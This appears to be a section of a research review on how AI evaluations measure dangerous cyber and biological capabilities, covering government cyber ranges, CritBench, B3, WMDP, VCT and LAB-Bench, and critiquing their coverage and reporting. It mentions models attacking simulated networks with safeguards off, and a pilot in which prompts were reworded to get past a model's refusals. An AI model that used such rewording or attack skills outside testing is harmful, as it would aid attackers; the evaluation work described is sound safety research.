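The results from the most demanding tests are in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, part of the UK government, tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where people or AI systems can practise attacks safely. It also has 95 narrower tasks on skills such as cryptography and finding flaws, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

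The institute's results on three ranges changed quickly during 2026:

| Range | What it simulates | Completed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 in May. GPT-5.5: 2 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | A 7-step attack on an industrial control system | Claude Mythos Preview: none in April, 3 of 10 in May |
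| Zero Energy | An attack on a better-defended network | GPT-5.6 Sol: none. GPT-6.2 Astra: 12 of 12 |

The April figures come from the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), and the May figures from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

The institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to complete The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Opus would have scored zero under pass/fail scoring. The models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and their performance was still improving at that limit.

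A planted weakness makes a range easier than a real network, because a way in is guaranteed. The institute built Zero Energy without a deliberate route through it, and consulted the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on its series of harder ranges. GPT-6 Astra also solved Zero Energy in every run it completed. The range narrows one of the gaps Missotten and colleagues described, because a model has to connect many steps on a network with no designed solution.

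The result is strong evidence of what the models can do with their safeguards off, as they were in these tests. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

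This result is weaker evidence about networks in general. Twelve successes in 12 runs make it likely that the model's true success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%, since a model with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row only 5% of the time. But all 12 runs were on one network, so we can't use them to calculate a margin of error for other networks. Thesis9 also noted that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start.

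It's also hard to tell what part of the domain the ranges represent. The security company SpecterOps designed and built the ranges behind the institute's research on multi-step attacks, according to the institute's statement on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*, so people who know the work helped decide what the ranges contain. A test plan would go further and show how much of each range is devoted to each tactic, and why.

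### Industrial systems

Most cyber benchmarks concern ordinary office computers and websites, although an attack on a power grid or water plant could do far more harm. The Cooling Tower range was meant to fill this gap, but in April Mythos Preview got stuck on the parts that involved ordinary computers. Its failure is therefore almost no evidence of whether it could handle the industrial part.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tests industrial skills directly, with 81 tasks about digital substations, which control the flow of electricity in a power grid. In 30 tasks a model reads configuration files, in 30 it analyses recorded network traffic, and in 21 it interacts with a live simulated device. The tasks correspond to four tactics in ATT&CK's separate list for industrial systems: discovery, collection, evasion and impact. A model starts with the files or a connection to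 the device, so the benchmark doesn't test how an attacker would get them.

GPT-5.1 did best, scoring 86.4% overall. The live tasks were much harder than the others unless models had special software for communicating with the equipment. GPT-5.1 succeeded on 60% of the live tasks with only general tools and on 98% with the special software. Someone who tested it only with general tools might have concluded that it lacked a skill, when it mainly lacked a tool that Keppler and colleagues were able to build.

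CritBench's scores also show how much weights matter. About three-quarters of the tasks involve only reading and analysing data, and the overall score counts every task equally. Without the special software, two other models look the same:

| Model | Configuration files | Recorded traffic | Live device | Overall, by number of tasks | If live tasks counted for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 78.3% | 76.7% | 48.3% | 69.9% | 62.9% |
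| Qwen3.5 | 80.5% | 90.0% | 25.5% | 69.8% | 55.4% |

The last column gives half the weight to the live tasks and divides the other half equally between files and traffic. An attacker has to act on the equipment to cause a blackout, which is a good argument for giving the live tasks more weight, and GPT-5 mini is clearly ahead when they get it. Keppler and colleagues had no survey of practitioners from which to work out how much more weight to give them.

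### Defenders who respond

The institute's ranges have no security team trying to stop the attack. Professional defenders may notice an attacker and shut down the machines it is using, so the attacker has to adapt to their actions as well as to the network.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) measured the effect of adding AI defenders to several cyber ranges. AI attackers succeeded between 41% and 100% of the time without defenders, depending on the range, and between 0% and 55% of the time with them. In one scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. In another, the attacker still broke in against the same defender, but took three times as long and compromised 45% fewer machines.

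*AgentCyberRange* (June 2026) also included active defences in its tests. AI systems could move through networks like those of real companies, but they set off alerts, struggled with long sequences of steps after the break-in, and their results varied widely between runs.

Both studies predate the Zero Energy results. Stronger attackers may cope better when defenders respond, but defenders can use stronger models too. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes support a conclusion only about unmonitored networks until someone tests it against a capable defender on a network like Zero Energy.

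## How expert panels have listed the tasks in a biological threat

MITRE can keep its catalogue of cyberattack techniques up to date because intrusions are common and investigators study the traces. Biological attacks are rare, and researchers can't rely on surveys of the people who have attempted them. A list of the tasks involved therefore has to come from old cases and the judgment of experts who have never carried out such an attack.

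The closest public parallel to a job analysis for a harmful activity is the Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework, which covers only bacterial weapons. Two firms, Nemesys Insights and Frontier Design Group, described it in three papers in December 2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, lists it among its completed grant projects (Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*).

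### From a draft outline to 117 tasks

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models I* describes how Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) made their list of tasks. They first drafted an outline of a biological attack from the published literature and their own earlier work. Ten biosecurity experts then reviewed the draft, looking mainly for parts that were missing or wrong. The experts' current and former employers included the White House science office, the FBI's directorate for weapons of mass destruction and several universities.

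The finished outline has nine categories divided into 27 elements. Ackerman and colleagues call it a schema rather than a chain because an attacker may take different routes, skip steps or go back to earlier ones.

The same ten experts then listed the tasks in each element, starting with the elements they knew best. They had to leave out tasks that any terrorist attack might need, and to prefer tasks that would stay much the same for at least five years. They also rated each task in four ways:

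- whether it is essential to an attack or merely helpful
- whether it depends on the choice of bacterium, the attacker's objective or the route taken
- whether it is technical, operational or a mixture
- how much an AI model could help with it, from not at all to extensively

After the researchers merged duplicates, 117 tasks remained.

The first rating is valuable because O\*NET and the NICE Framework have nothing quite like it. It marks a task as "essential" if the attack fails without it, whereas a high importance score in O\*NET means that the task matters to the job. The rating doesn't show how hard the task is, so it can't identify a bottleneck by itself.

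The two rules for choosing tasks also narrow the domain. Leaving out general terrorist work keeps the list focused on biology, but an AI model could still help an attacker with that work. The five-year rule keeps the list useful for longer but excludes tasks that depend on new technology, which is a drawback when testing a model against Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons.

### From tasks to questions

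Seven experts and eight non-experts then wrote questions that an attacker might ask while trying to complete each task. The non-experts were graduate students or people of similar ability, with little or no technical background in biology. At least three people, including one expert, wrote questions for each task, and five people wrote them for tasks where the panel had said AI could help extensively.

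This produced 2,991 questions, about 26 per task. Reviewers removed those that were incomprehensible or easy to answer without AI, and merged those that asked the same thing. They set aside questions about terrorism in general for possible use in other tests. That left 1,361:

| Category | Elements | Tasks | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioweapon determination | 3 | 15 | 181 |
| Target selection | 2 | 7 | 91 |
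| Agent determination | 2 | 8 | 133 |
| Acquisition | 5 | 24 | 279 |
| Production | 4 | 20 | 268 |
| Weaponization | 3 | 10 | 113 |
| Delivery and execution | 4 | 15 | 171 |
| Attack enhancement | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Operational security | 3 | 13 | 95 |
| Total | 27 | 117 | 1,361 |

These counts are not a test plan, since nobody decided that acquisition deserved a fifth of the questions. It has a fifth because the experts happened to divide it into 24 tasks. The extra writers also gave more weight to tasks where the panel expected AI to be useful. Ackerman and colleagues admit that these expectations are "hardly a definitive judgment". If the panel underestimated AI's usefulness for some task, the test will tend to have fewer questions about that task and be less likely to reveal the mistake.

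The questions were only a starting point for the prompts that a tester would give to a model. In the second paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe gathering more than 7,000 candidate prompts from people writing prompts online, red-team exercises and existing benchmarks. They linked the candidates to the task list, removed duplicates, checked quality and kept only prompts that could reveal uplift. The final set, the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), has 1,010 prompts.

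A prompt could reveal uplift if a person with an ordinary search engine would struggle to answer it. The information might not be online, or it might take hours to collect. Some prompts needed more analysis than a simple search could provide, and for others the search gave a wrong answer.

This filter makes sense for measuring what AI adds to existing resources, but it makes B3 a poor sample of the work as a whole. An important task will have few prompts if search engines already handle it well. A low score on B3 could therefore support a claim that the model adds little to a search engine, but not that its user couldn't carry out an attack.

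### Forty right answers or fifty

Ackerman and colleagues use an invented example to explain why they organised the questions. Two models answer 100 biosecurity questions. The first gets 40 right and the second gets 50, so the second looks like the greater risk.

The questions can be sorted into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk. The first model gets four right in every group. The second gets every question right in the five groups that measure accuracy and novelty, but none right in the five that measure potential damage and uplift. The first model therefore leads by 20 to 0 on the 50 questions about damage and uplift. Someone who cares mostly about those two aspects would worry more about the first model, despite its lower total.

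Whether grouping favours the model with the more even scores depends on how the groups are related. If the ten groups were steps that every attack needs, the second model would be no help with half of them. But if they were alternative routes to the same result, the second model could fully explain five routes and the first model none. In a second example from Ackerman and colleagues, a model fails 75% of the questions, but the 25% it gets right give fairly complete instructions for one task. Testers therefore need to know which tasks are necessary and which are alternatives, and the panel's first two ratings begin to record this.

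Grouping also makes double counting easier to see. If 20 questions depend on the same piece of knowledge, a model gains 20 points by learning it, which looks like broad progress in an ungrouped total.

### The pilot

The third paper, *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025), reports a trial of B3 on one open-source model. The researchers reworded the prompts to get past the model's safeguards, and it refused only about 8% of them. They don't name the model because that might help an attacker choose one that rarely refuses.

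Fifteen experts rated the answers, with 200 to 400 answers each. They scored accuracy, completeness and the hazard to the public from 0 to 10. The researchers set two thresholds, 6 for readers who want to be cautious and 8 for those who will tolerate more risk:

| Rating | Average score | Answers at 6 or above | Answers at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 7.32 | 87.7% | 62.8% |
| Completeness | 4.75 | 42.3% | 13.0% |
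| Hazard | 3.43 | 17.8% | 5.0% |
| All three together | | 10.0% | 1.0% |

The model was usually accurate but often left out details that a user would need. The experts also rated how novel each answer was and whether a user would likely accept it. The researchers combined all five ratings into one risk score. They gave the model an overall grade of B+ at the lower threshold and A− at the higher one, and concluded that it posed a relatively low biosecurity risk.

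That grade pools all the answers, which is much the same mistake as comparing 40 with 50. The 10% of answers that reached 6 on all three scales could matter a lot if they clustered on the essential tasks of a single route, but they might be of little use if they were scattered across the task list. The paper breaks the results down by category, where the share ranges from 0% to 16%, but not by task. The researchers could check how those answers were distributed across tasks, because they had linked every prompt to a task.

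The paper also has some errors in its figures. It gives the number of rated answers as 942, but reports that 124 of them, or 10.1%, exceeded the lower limit for the combined risk score. If 124 answers were 10.1% of the total, the total would be about 1,228, and the percentages for the nine categories fit that larger number.

Another measure counts an answer as risky if it is hazardous, or if it is both accurate and complete. In the first category, 17.9% of answers were hazardous and 32.9% were complete, so at most 50.8% could count as risky, but the table gives 90.2%. The columns in the paper's table for converting percentages into grades are probably reversed, because as printed it would turn the C, A and A underlying the B+ into F, B and B. The percentages in the table above are consistent with one another and are a better guide than the grades.

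The category percentages also show that the mix of subjects changed between the task list and the pilot. The percentages for operational security are all multiples of one twenty-ninth, which suggests that the experts rated only 29 answers on it. Operational security has 11% of the tasks and 7% of the questions, but it had only about 2% of the rated answers. Production rose from 17% of the tasks to about 26% of the answers. The mix changed partly because the researchers ran many prompts twice with different bacteria, which was unnecessary for prompts that name no bacterium.

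Even so, the result is odd for this project, because one of Ackerman and colleagues' main complaints about earlier benchmarks was that they neglected the parts of an attack that aren't strictly biological. The panel put those parts on the task list, but later steps removed much of their weight, which a check of the list alone would not have revealed.

### Experts who have never done the work

In an ordinary job analysis, the panel consists of people who do the job or supervise it. As far as Ackerman and colleagues know, nobody on their panel or research team has planned or carried out a biological attack. They cite Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who argue that an evaluation works only if the evaluators are at least as good as the attackers at finding harmful uses.

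Ackerman and colleagues reply that their experts have assessed real threats for governments or written case studies of past ones. These experts probably have a broader view of the history of biological weapons than most attackers do. But the researchers accept that an attacker may be more motivated to find an unusual route, and they say benchmarks aren't enough without red teaming.

This is a good reply about breadth, because a scholar may have studied dozens of routes and an attacker needs only one. It is less convincing about detail, because case studies often omit the small difficulties that determine whether work succeeds. Job analysts learn about these difficulties by asking workers to describe critical incidents.

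There was also no large survey to correct the panel's mistakes. The ten people who reviewed the outline also listed the tasks, and the question writers worked from the finished list. If all ten experts overlooked something, the red-team exercises were the best chance to catch it. In these exercises, Ackerman and colleagues planned to have people of different skill levels play attackers in invented scenarios, partly to find prompts their other methods would miss.

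Differences in skill are a further difficulty. A nursing licensing exam is written for newly qualified nurses, but the possible attackers range from a small group of extremists to a state with its own laboratories. An answer that greatly helps the extremists may add nothing to what the state already knows. Ackerman and colleagues think earlier benchmarks put too little emphasis on less skilled attackers. These people are more likely to attempt an attack, they gain more from a model's help, and they can still do substantial harm.

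The eight non-experts were there to represent them. Those whose backgrounds the paper describes include a doctoral candidate in criminology and terrorism and a master's student in nonproliferation. They may not know much biology, but they are trained in research and have read about terrorism, so their questions are probably better than those of many real novices. The researchers assume that people who study attackers' tactics can imitate their thinking reasonably well, but the pilot didn't test this.

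The task ratings don't solve the problem either. They record whether a task depends on the bacterium, the objective or the route, but not whether it depends on the attacker's skill. A tester couldn't use them to pick out only the tasks that a small, untrained group would face.

### A list that outsiders can't check

O\*NET and the NICE Framework are public, so anyone can look for a missing task. Ackerman and colleagues restrict their full list of 117 tasks to vetted users because it might serve as a blueprint for an attack. In the public version of the outline, they also removed most of the detail from the last four categories, which contain 43 of the tasks (37%).

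The same paper presents openness as one of the method's strengths, since other researchers, developers and policymakers can criticise a written structure. For now, only people with access can do so fully. The researchers offer the full outline, without the tasks, on request to people with an established record in AI safety. Everyone else can see that there are 24 tasks under acquisition, but not whether any are missing.

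The secrecy goes well beyond this project. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), much of the key evidence about malicious actors, their technical bottlenecks and AI's biological risks is confidential to prevent misuse. This confidentiality affects both the quality of a task list and public trust in it. The people who know most about where past attackers got stuck may be unable to tell a panel, and even if they could, the panel might be unable to publish what it learned.

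To check the first panel's list for missing tasks, a second panel could draw up its own list without seeing the first. The two panels could then publish only the number of tasks that appeared on both lists, which would be better than publishing the lists. Low agreement would suggest that at least one panel had missed many tasks. High agreement would be weaker evidence that the lists were complete, because people who have read the same case studies are likely to overlook the same tasks. Ackerman and colleagues report no such check.

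### Starting from past cases

A researcher can also begin with someone who succeeded at harmful technical work. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) study a Norwegian extremist who built a bomb for an attack in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and learned mostly from the internet.

His case is useful to a job analyst because he kept a detailed record of what he did. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia about the RAND paper, describes the record as part laboratory notebook and part manual. Besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around shortages and repeatedly find out why something had failed. A panel that lists tasks in order could easily leave out this problem-solving because it doesn't belong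 to any one step.

Brent and McKelvey drew on this case and earlier efforts to document laboratory work to derive "elements of success", parts of a technical project that a model can help with in words. Examples in an earlier version of the paper include obtaining materials and carrying out technical procedures. They then questioned three AI models from 2024 about a virology procedure and judged that the models gave accurate guidance. They want future benchmarks to use a framework of this kind.

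Brent and McKelvey argue that much of what people call tacit knowledge breaks down into smaller parts that a model can explain. They are mainly disputing the belief that tacit knowledge protects us. If laboratory work depends on skills that nobody can put into words, a chatbot can't teach it, and a test of written answers exaggerates the danger.

The evidence for this is weak in places. The extremist made explosives rather than a biological weapon, so the comparison relies on Brent and McKelvey's view that his work was at least as complex as the relevant biology. He is also only one case, and they chose him because he succeeded. The failures of people who tried something similar and gave up would reveal more about the bottlenecks, but those people rarely leave a manual.

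In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws the opposite conclusion from the history of state weapons programmes, arguing that work is "more than a succession of tasks" and that some knowledge belongs to a team rather than to any of its members. One Soviet plant received samples and extensive written protocols from the institute that had designed a weapon, but took five years to produce it. The plant's staff needed the designers to come and work beside them, and then had to adapt the process to their own equipment and conditions.

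If this is right, even a complete task list under-represents the domain, because it leaves out the difficulty of fitting the stages together. A model could pass a test on every task without making a programme much more likely to succeed. But a Soviet factory that had to produce a weapon in bulk had problems that a small group might never face. The two histories lead to different task lists largely because they concern different attackers.

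Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI, agree more with Brent and McKelvey. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak et al. (2026) argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined a 2025 experiment in which AI had not helped novices much. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle. Better models could reduce the difficulty by correcting that advice, even if novices gained no hands-on experience.

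### Starting from policy or from a chain of steps

Other test writers have used shorter lists. *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) takes its eight risk categories from the Biological Weapons Convention, World Health Organization guidance, US executive orders and the EU's AI Act. Using outside sources guards against choosing categories to suit the test, but these documents, like those behind AIR 2024, are about harms rather than work. For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues worked in the reverse order from Ackerman's team. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote prompts first, and the researchers then checked for missing themes and commissioned more prompts, for a total of 542. Writing prompts first tends to produce natural questions, but the check can find gaps only in themes that somebody has already listed.

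Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), most of them at SecureBio, start from the steps an attacker would have to take to cause harm. Their paper, *ABC-Bench*, presents three biology tasks for AI agents and sets out seven principles for such tests. One is that the tasks should together represent a chain of risk, so that a tester can use the results to estimate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. Another is that tasks across benchmarks should sample a wide range of relevant abilities. The other five are to measure abilities that could cause serious harm, to give models the tools they would normally have, to score objectively, to make tests quick to run, and to compare models with carefully described human experts.

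The chain principle covers how success at one step affects the next, which a list of 117 tasks does not. It also assumes that the tester knows the chain. Ackerman and colleagues stopped using the word "chain" because their experts described loops and alternative routes, so a model that fails at one step may only need a different route.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their three tasks leave out some steps of the chain. They also prefer scoring by computer and want tests that can keep up with new model releases, and these two principles make it hard to include steps that depend on judgment or manual work. B3 can include more questions of judgment because experts read every answer, but this required 15 experts to rate hundreds of answers each to test a single model.

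ABC-Bench includes a human comparison, which B3 lacks. Liu and colleagues gave experienced biologists with programming skills up to five hours per task. The biologists' average scores on the three tasks were 0.33, 0.22 and 0.20 out of 1, and every model tested beat the median expert on all three. Without those figures, a reader might see a model's score of 0.4 as weak. B3 instead uses its choice of prompts to compare models with search engines, so its results don't show how well a biologist, or a novice given a week, would answer the same questions.

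## What biology benchmarks test and leave out

Ackerman and colleagues based B3 on a list of tasks, but the biology benchmarks that AI developers usually report are not based on one. Some benchmark designers chose topics by thinking through how an attack might unfold, and others drew on ordinary research or on laboratory work they knew from experience. Nearly all of these benchmarks are written tests, and the best AI models now outscore human experts on several.

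### Knowledge of dangerous subjects

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests a model's knowledge with 4,157 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,520 concern biology and the rest cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. Li and colleagues wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge that researchers could also use to develop "unlearning", the removal of such knowledge from a trained model.

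Li and colleagues began with a threat model, a description of how someone might carry out an attack. In biology, the attack starts with planning, moves through repeated cycles of designing, building, testing and learning, and ends with release. They aimed to cover every stage and consulted outside biosecurity experts about the topics. They named topics for planning, building, testing and learning, but none specifically for design. For release, they relied mostly on questions about past attacks because they were wary of publishing anything more sensitive.

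They also didn't explain how they divided the biology questions among topics. Viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, have 345 questions (23%), while a category on wider access to pathogens has 152 (10%). For cybersecurity, they gave 65% of the questions to finding flaws and preparing attacks because they considered this the hardest stage. Reconnaissance has 21 of the 2,225 cyber questions, or about 1%, although Google's experts estimated that it accounts for 19% of an attack's cost.

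Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, but kept them as a private test. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that leaving out the most sensitive questions did little to distort the scores. But the comparison doesn't cover topics on which nobody wrote a question, and both models were weak by current standards.

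### Research tasks and faulty protocols

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers ordinary biology research rather than attacks. Its 2,457 multiple-choice questions fall into eight categories (Rodriques, 2024). The questions involve finding information in papers and databases, reading figures and tables, working with DNA sequences, and understanding protocols (written instructions for laboratory work).

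One category has 41 multi-step problems about cloning DNA. These were so laborious that the people recruited to provide a human baseline often didn't think them worth the effort. Rodriques acknowledged that the baseline may therefore understate how well trained biologists can do, so a model that beats it would not necessarily outperform a biologist who made a full effort.

Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) introduced *LABBench2* because models had nearly reached the top score on parts of the original LAB-Bench. They conceded that the original used multiple choice to make grading easier, and that some of its tasks were unrealistic. For example, it gave a model the figure it needed, whereas a scientist would have to find the right paper first. The new version covers much the same kinds of work in more realistic conditions, and models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%.

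Its 1,912 tasks are unevenly spread:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and reading papers, patents and clinical trials | 1,287 | 67% |
| Working with biological sequences | 400 | 21% |
| Finding errors in protocols | 125 | 7% |
| Getting data from databases | 86 | 4% |
| Planning a complete cloning experiment | 14 | 1% |

These shares partly reflect how easy each kind of task was to produce. A biologist wrote 20 templates for the sequence tasks, and software turned each into 20 variants. Laurent and colleagues also made three versions of each task about figures and tables. The cloning plans are much closer to whole pieces of work than any of these tasks, but there are only 14 of them.

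Contractors who had or were pursuing biology PhDs wrote most of the reading tasks and all of the protocol tasks. For the database tasks, Laurent and colleagues used a method similar to the frequency survey in a job analysis. They had a language model identify the data sources used in 1,000 recent biology papers, ranked the sources, and had experts edit and add to the list, which produced 43 sources. No other part of the benchmark has comparable evidence for its choice of topics.

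For the protocol tasks, a contractor inserts an error into a working protocol, describes the failure it would cause, and asks what went wrong. The original LAB-Bench also used invented errors. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) doubted that such errors resemble the ones people make. They also pointed out that an attacker could look up the correct published protocol.

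BioLP-bench tests a similar ability. A model has to find and correct mistakes in common protocols, and another model grades the answers, according to LLM Stats' *BioLP-Bench*. Its creator, Ivanov, compared two models' scores with their scores on ProtocolQA, the protocol part of LAB-Bench:

| Model | ProtocolQA | BioLP-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (earlier version) | 48% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 17% |

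The two models score nearly the same on one test, but GPT-4o scores more than twice as high as the other model on the second. Ivanov concluded that the tests may not measure what their authors think, and that nobody knows why the results differ. Guessing may explain part of the difference, since it raises scores on a multiple-choice test and makes weak models look more alike. Two old models are not much evidence, but a developer could have used either test to report on "protocol troubleshooting", and the choice would have changed readers' impression of the models.

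### Troubleshooting from experience

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, often with images. To get a question right, a model has to select every correct answer and no wrong ones. SecureBio limits the test to virology methods that could be used for both legitimate research and harm. It excludes general molecular biology and overtly hazardous material.

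SecureBio has separate tests for some of what VCT leaves out. For one, a panel of experts chose the methods they considered essential in any molecular biology laboratory. Another covers a few human pathogens that a panel judged especially worrying. Choosing topics this way resembles the panel stage of a job analysis, although a list of methods or pathogens is not a list of the tasks in an attack.

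Cai, in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, explains that SecureBio wants each test to measure one capability, so that testers can combine several into a suite for a particular kind of attack. This reasonably defends narrow tests, but someone still has to show that the suite covers the attack. Cai also acknowledges that VCT covers only single exchanges. A person with a failing experiment would go back to the model repeatedly with new results.

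OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench relies on unpublished experience. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked experts with PhDs to write protocols that they had used and that were not available online. For each protocol, the experts wrote three questions about what would happen if someone did a step wrong. The researchers focused on physical details that are hard to learn from a paper. They received more than 100 protocols and kept 52, for a total of 156 questions. Twelve other experts answered one question per protocol to provide a human baseline.

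This makes it much less likely that a model has memorised the answers. But the topics depend on which experts OpenAI recruited and what those experts had worked on. The researchers chose the final 52 protocols for their quality, so the protocols may not represent the whole range of laboratory work.

Questions could also come from records of real work. Benchling's *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* describes studying thousands of real experiments to find the changes scientists made to get protocols working. Several experts reviewed the changes before Benchling turned them into test tasks. This is similar to collecting critical incidents in a job analysis, and it avoids having to invent errors. However, the records come from legitimate laboratories, where people have equipment and colleagues that an attacker may lack.

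### What developers were testing in 2025

Ho and Berg examined eight AI developers' biological evaluations in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The public question sets that developers used most were VCT and parts of LAB-Bench and WMDP.

LAB-Bench and WMDP were already largely saturated, meaning that models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly show further improvement. Ho and Berg found VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two. Many WMDP questions reminded them of a science quiz, and LAB-Bench was not designed to measure dangerous abilities. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, which compares results on eight tests, similarly criticizes most benchmarks for measuring what models know rather than what they can do.

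Anthropic described ten biological evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any.

Even Anthropic's descriptions left out basic facts. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and those with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set one threshold for concern at five times that baseline, which would be 125%. Ho and Berg couldn't tell whether a score above 100% was possible, and Anthropic hadn't published the scoring rubric.

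They concluded that the evaluations weren't strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that they made the risk plausible enough to justify Anthropic's extra safeguards. Models have also improved substantially on VCT since then. SecureBio reported that an early version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, higher than any expert who had taken the test. VCT can still measure progress, since even Mythos 5.1 later scored only 58%, but it can no longer show that the best models know less than experts.

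### Questions that no longer separate models

An average score doesn't show which questions are still useful for comparing models. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, estimates this from the pattern of right and wrong answers. It places models and questions on one scale. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability:

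P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The number a is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 3, and a is 1.5. On an easy question of difficulty −2, both succeed more than 99% of the time, so their answers barely help tell them apart. On a question of difficulty 2.5, the weaker model succeeds 32% of the time and the stronger one 68%.

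*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), applied this method to biology benchmarks. It found that many tasks no longer help distinguish between models, but that a group of harder tasks still does. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that the researchers thought relevant to real-world risk, which is some reason to worry. But their view of which tasks are relevant is a theoretical judgment, and a statistical model of test answers can't confirm it.

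The method also relies on assumptions that AI benchmarks may not meet. One, discussed in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), is that a model's answers to different questions are independent once its ability is taken into account. Questions that depend on the same fact would violate this assumption.

Choosing questions by how well they separate models can also make a test's coverage worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed the answers of 192 models to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found that 1–3% of the questions were enough to predict models' performance. A test that short might rank models well but omit most of the subject. An important task that every model can do is useless for ranking them, but a test of what models can do should still include it because any of them could help an attacker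 with it.

### Why secret tests are hard to judge

STREAM is a standard for what developers should disclose about their chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, October 2025) used it to assess the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were met only in part, and seven were not met by any report. No report included an example question, a full account of how the testers got the model to perform its best, or a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

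A small difference in method can hide an improvement between models. OpenAI tested o3 and its predecessor o1 on an easier version of VCT, in which a model selects one answer, and both scored 59%. SecureBio tested them on the harder version, in which a model has to select all the correct answers, and o1 scored 35% while o3 scored 44%.

Anthropic described one of its private tests for Claude Opus 4 as 33 questions about biological weapons and steps in weaponization. Reed and colleagues couldn't tell from this description whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan. They recommend publishing at least one example question, with dangerous details removed if necessary.

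An example would show what kind of question the test contains, but not how much of the subject it covers. To calculate coverage, a reader needs a list of the relevant tasks and a record of which ones the questions concern. The 33 questions might be spread across the subject, or most might concern a single step. Even if each covered a different task, they would cover only 28% of a list as long as Ackerman and colleagues' 117 tasks.

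Wallace and colleagues describe two private sets of questions that OpenAI made with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The questions cover five stages from the initial idea to release, including acquisition. So written tests can cover more than laboratory work, but here too, outsiders don't know how many questions each stage has.

Developers have good reasons to keep such questions private, but they could publish how many fall into each broad category, as Ackerman and colleagues did. STREAM's checklist includes the total number of questions but not this breakdown, so a developer could meet every criterion and still leave readers unable to judge coverage.

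### Skill, supplies and organisation

Missotten and colleagues published a table comparing six cyber benchmarks against the same 14 tactics, but there seems to be no public equivalent for biology. Question counts are available for WMDP and LABBench2, but each benchmark uses its own categories, so the counts can't show how much of an attack the two cover together. Researchers have measured benchmark saturation and compared models with experts, but the claim that biology tests miss the hardest parts of making a weapon rests on argument and historical cases.

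VCT, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench are all described as tests of laboratory work, whereas Ackerman and colleagues' outline also includes target selection and operational security. Nobody has established how much of an attack's difficulty lies in the parts the benchmarks leave out.

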